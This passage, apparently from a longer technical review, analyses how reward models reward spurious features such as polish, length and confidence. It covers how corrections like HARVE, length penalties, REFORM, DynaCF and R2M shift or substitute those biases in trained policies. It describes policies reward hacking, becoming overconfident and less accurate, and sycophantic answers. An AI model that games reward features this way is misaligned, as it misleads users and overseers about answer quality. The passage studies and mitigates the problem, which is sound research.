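At strength 1 the good and flawed answers tie, and at 1.25 the good answer scores higher. The edit has given a positive weight to correctness, which the hidden state encoded but the head didn't use. The edit can also overcorrect. If the true value is 2c + p, correctness should count twice as much as polish, but at strength 1.25 it counts three times as much, and at 2.5 the head penalizes polish. Liu and colleagues chose strengths between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so in every case they reversed the head's response to the hacking directions instead of just removing it.

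The edit can't restore a feature that the hidden state lacks. If the hidden state contains nothing about correctness, the hidden states of good and flawed answers differ only in polish, and v = (0, 1). At strength 1.25 the head becomes (0, −0.25), which ranks these pairs correctly by penalizing polish. It is still blind to correctness and misranks any pair in which the good answer is more polished.

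HARVE also does little when the reward head gives correctness no weight. If the flawed answers are less correct but equally polished, v = (−1, 0) and w·v = 0, so the formula leaves the head unchanged even though the hidden state encodes correctness. In practice w·v is always positive, because the method uses only pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher, but it can be tiny. If the cosine between w and v is 0.02, an edit of strength 1.75 changes it to about −0.015, which flips the ranking but leaves the score gap negligible. Adding a multiple of the correctness direction to w, or fitting a new head to correctness labels, would address this case more directly.

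### Gains, losses and an untested step

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted flaws, although the accuracies in their results table give a gain of about 24. GRM's accuracy rose from 46.5% to 82.9%, whereas fine-tuning it on the same pairs mixed with general preference data reached at most 54.3%.

On the untargeted flaws, five models improved and three lost 0.4 to 1.9 points. Some losses on RM-Bench's hard set were larger. GRM's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics, and the smallest Skywork model lost 7 points on code.

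Even the gains on the hard set are ambiguous, because the correct answer there always has the plainer style. A head that penalizes polish would improve on this set without detecting any more errors. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for the easier sets, where the two answers have the same style or the correct one is more polished. They also considered RM-Bench performance when choosing α, so the benchmark isn't an independent test.

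They then tried removing parts of the hacking directions. Removing only a general style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact. The polish example gives the same pattern without any interaction. Removing (0, 1) from the head at strength 1 leaves (0, 0), which scores every answer the same. Removing (−1, 0) changes nothing, and only removing the combined direction moves weight from polish to correctness.

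Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited reward model. The edit could have side effects that ranking accuracy doesn't measure. In the example, an edit at strength 1 shortens the head from length 1 to 0.6, which narrows the spread of scores. The same KL coefficient β therefore restrains the policy roughly 1.7 times as strongly.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens to a policy when developers correct one fault in a reward model. They define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear prediction of its score from those features, over the audit distribution:

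g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

where Φ is the vector of features. This is an ordinary regression without an intercept. The basic correction for one feature φᵢ subtracts gᵢφᵢ from the reward. On the audit distribution, reliance on φᵢ then becomes zero and reliance on every other listed feature stays the same, so an audit of the corrected feature is certain to look successful.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of training a policy on the corrected reward by comparing that policy with one trained on the original reward. They consider how true value changes and whether spurious features (those that don't contribute to true value) change, apart from the corrected one. In a success, true value rises and the other spurious features don't change. In bias substitution, another spurious feature changes and true value doesn't improve. In overcorrection, true value falls although no other spurious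 feature changes.

Their main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true value of every audited response. The proof needs only three features: length L, expressed confidence F and correctness c. The true value is c and the reward is L + F + c. In the audit distribution, the three features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so subtracting L leaves F + c. The proof then varies the reference policy. By the covariance formula for the KL-penalized optimum, dropping L from the reward changes the average of any other feature by −1/β times its correlation with length under that policy. At β = 0.5, the results are as follows.

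| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses, the rewards and the correction are identical in all four rows, so every audit score is too.

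The name "substitution" doesn't fit this proof well. The definition counts a change in either direction, but in the third row confidence falls along with length, so the policy hasn't replaced one exploit with another. Confidence would rise only if it were negatively correlated with length, which is plausible because hedging adds words.

The theorem also depends on the audit responses coming from somewhere other than the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if they do come from the reference policy, developers who know β can estimate both changes before training, as they can with the covariance formula. These estimates have the same weakness for rare responses.

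### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens of response. They ran four random seeds for each of three values of λ. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the policy had to give an answer and a probability that it was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

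| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. But at λ = 8, the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident, and its confidence was less predictive of whether an answer was right. These problems did not appear without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them.

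The run shows harm from the penalty more clearly than it shows a shift toward confidence. Accuracy fell by 15 points, though the 95% interval for the final figure is wide (29% to 52%), while confidence rose by only 4 points. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence among the new policy's responses, or whether the policy refused more questions. Removing hedges would explain the rise in confidence but not the drop in accuracy, which may come from drift caused by the updates that shortened the responses.

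A length penalty could also favor sycophancy, since sycophantic answers may be shorter. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. This run, however, showed no significant change in sycophancy.

### Corrections that pass the audit

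Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias by using five reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. One, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and there the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the correlation within prompts went from +0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger one for short answers. The quality of the selected responses fell for two reward models and rose for two, by less than 2 percentage points each.

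In the other correction, Fein and colleagues remove a length direction from the hidden state. This brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. The selected responses improved for four of the models and got worse for the fifth.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found that none had enough evidence to establish success by the review's definition. For five of the methods, true value fell in at least one setting, in some cases only in the retest above. Another twelve papers reported that a trained or selected policy improved, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on a policy's true value. The 25 methods without a recorded failure may still work, but the published results are compatible with substitution.

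The remedy is to compare the policies trained before and after the correction, and measure both true value and the other spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, which follows almost directly from defining the outcomes by those two measurements. In practice, they recommend:

- running best-of-N or a short policy training run with at least two different reference policies
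- tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as the spread of the reward scores
- trying weaker versions of a correction that lowers true value, since an improvement at partial strength means that the full correction overshot

A clean result applies only to the features someone measured. The measure of true value must also include whatever the reward model ignores, which is the hard part for open-ended answers.

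### Retraining on discovered failures

Retraining can change the transformer as well as the head. REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) searches for responses that the reward model misjudges and adds them to the preference data. It generates bad responses with high scores using a policy trained on the preference data with the labels reversed. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that raises the reward while keeping the text fluent. For good responses with low scores, it uses a normally trained policy and picks tokens that lower the reward. Pathmanathan and Huang do this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, keep the generated responses that the reward model ranks wrongly, and retrain.

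Retraining on bad variants found by search can both add and remove sensitivity. Suppose the reward depends only on polish (p), not correctness (c), and the chosen response in a pair has c = 1 and p = 1. The search might produce a bad variant with c = 0 and p = 2, which scores higher. In the new training pair, the chosen response is more correct but less polished than the variant. If correctness and polish always rose together in the original data, no original pair had this trade-off, so the new pair provides a training signal for separating them.

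But the labels come from policies trained on the same preferences. If raters never checked dates, reversing their choices doesn't train a policy to get dates wrong, so REFORM would leave the reward model blind to wrong dates. New human labels could help, and Pathmanathan and Huang note that the method allows for them.

The training set for Anthropic's dialogue data grew by 10%, to 46,790 pairs. On average, the retrained reward models were less affected by padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but slightly more affected by capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset. Each test used 512 pairs, so both drops could be due to chance. A Gemini model rated policies trained on the second dataset with PPO as somewhat less harmful, but nobody tested whether they became more accurate.

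### Counterfactual rewrites

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes sensitivity to style by reweighting training pairs. It uses simple rules to rewrite the chosen response without changing its content, for example by removing formatting. During training, it measures how much each rewrite changes the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and whether the rewrite reverses the preference. If removing a list cuts the gap from 1.5 to 0.9, the drop is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Reversals reduce the weight further, and the minimum weight is 0.1.

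Reweighting can make the reward model more sensitive to correctness only indirectly, by giving less weight to pairs that the model can rank only by style and so more influence to pairs that differ in substance. If the responses in every pair differ in correctness by the same amount as they differ in polish, reweighting can't separate the two, because every pair changes their weights in the same proportion.

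With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard set rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. It also rose from 74.4% to 78.2% on pairs with matched styles, and barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%) on pairs where style favors the correct answer. If the model had switched to preferring plain text, accuracy on those last pairs would have fallen sharply, so this is better evidence of real improvement than HARVE's hard-set results. Fixing the weights from measurements made before training lowered overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. The experiments didn't include policy training.

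Training on labeled rewrites can directly make the reward model sensitive to differences it missed, for example by pairing a correct answer with a copy that contains one wrong date. CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues (2026), builds extra training pairs from a language model's list of the qualities that should determine which answer is preferred. According to Lamparth and colleagues, policies trained with CROME's reward model won 59.9% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4% for policies trained with the uncorrected one. CROME can only cover qualities that the language model lists and can judge.

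### Separate heads and objectives

Developers can also ask raters about correctness, verbosity and other qualities separately, and train a head for each. This makes the reward model more sensitive when the separate question leads raters to check something they had ignored. A head for correctness won't help if raters still guess, or if its weight in the final score is near zero. Combining the heads into one number also makes it possible again for a policy to raise its score by improving one quality at the expense of another. Lamparth and colleagues cite a policy trained with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. When its developers raised the weight on relevance, answers became shorter and the other two rewards fell.

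Extra heads can instead remove sensitivity. ODIN, by Chen and colleagues (2024), trains one head to follow length and a second to be uncorrelated with it, and uses only the second for policy training. This nearly eliminated the correlation with length, largely preserved accuracy, and gave better policies at the same response length. ArmoRM removes the correlation with predicted verbosity from each of its 19 objectives, but it then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so the final score can still be correlated with verbosity.

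### Updating the reward model during policy training

As the policy changes, a fixed reward model has to score responses that look less and less like its training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the reward model after every policy update. The method, R2M, adds a small attention module that feeds the policy's own hidden states into the reward model. R2M updates only this module and the reward model's head, which keeps the extra computation low.

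R2M uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it takes the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring one. A second loss term widens the differences among scores for the same prompt.

Whether the method adds or removes sensitivity depends on the reward model's existing preferences. Suppose the head's weights on correctness and polish are (0, 1), so that only polish affects the ranking, and the two features have correlation ρ across the policy's responses. On average, the top response then has ρ more units of correctness than the bottom one for each extra unit of polish. Training on such pairs pushes the head toward (ρ, 1). At ρ = 0.3 correctness gains some weight, but at ρ = −0.3 its weight becomes negative and the reward model starts to give errors higher scores.

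The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs nevertheless rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 34.5%, compared with 28.4% for the same training method with a fixed reward model. Updating only the head gave 31.0%, and replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. Perhaps the starting reward model was accurate enough for its extreme scores to be mostly right. Huang and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy or any other feature that the original labels might have missed, and self-generated labels can't add information about such features.

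### When training for invariance creates blindness

Training a reward model to ignore style is safe only where style has no bearing on what users want. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025), in which balancing the training data by length and separating length into its own head each reduced length bias but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A reward model trained to ignore length has a new blind direction when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation.

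Patterning (Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reweights preference pairs to improve results on RM-Bench, is a more extreme case. The retrained reward model's accuracy fell by 44 points on one set of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Reducing the weight of those pairs weakened the model's preference for long answers, but also its preference for answering rather than refusing.

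HARVE's style experiment suggests that the same problem exists inside the hidden state. Liu and colleagues estimated the style direction by comparing the longest good answers with the shortest. In the smaller InternLM2 model, removing that direction lowered accuracy by 15 points on the targeted flaws and 11 points on the others. Longer legal answers probably contain more of the required elements, so the direction reflected substance as well as style. Defenses against pixel changes similarly made image classifiers insensitive to changes that turned one digit into another.

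Some new blindness can be worth accepting. In the earlier example of a policy dividing its effort between correctness and polish, rewarding only polish gives a true value of 1, while rewarding only correctness gives 2, close to the best possible 2.24. A reward model that ignores polish is therefore much less harmful here than one that ignores correctness. To avoid either fault, developers could train the reward model on different edits to the same response, teaching it to give equal scores when only the formatting changes and a lower score when a fact becomes wrong. Whether a change in length or caveats should affect the score depends on the prompt.
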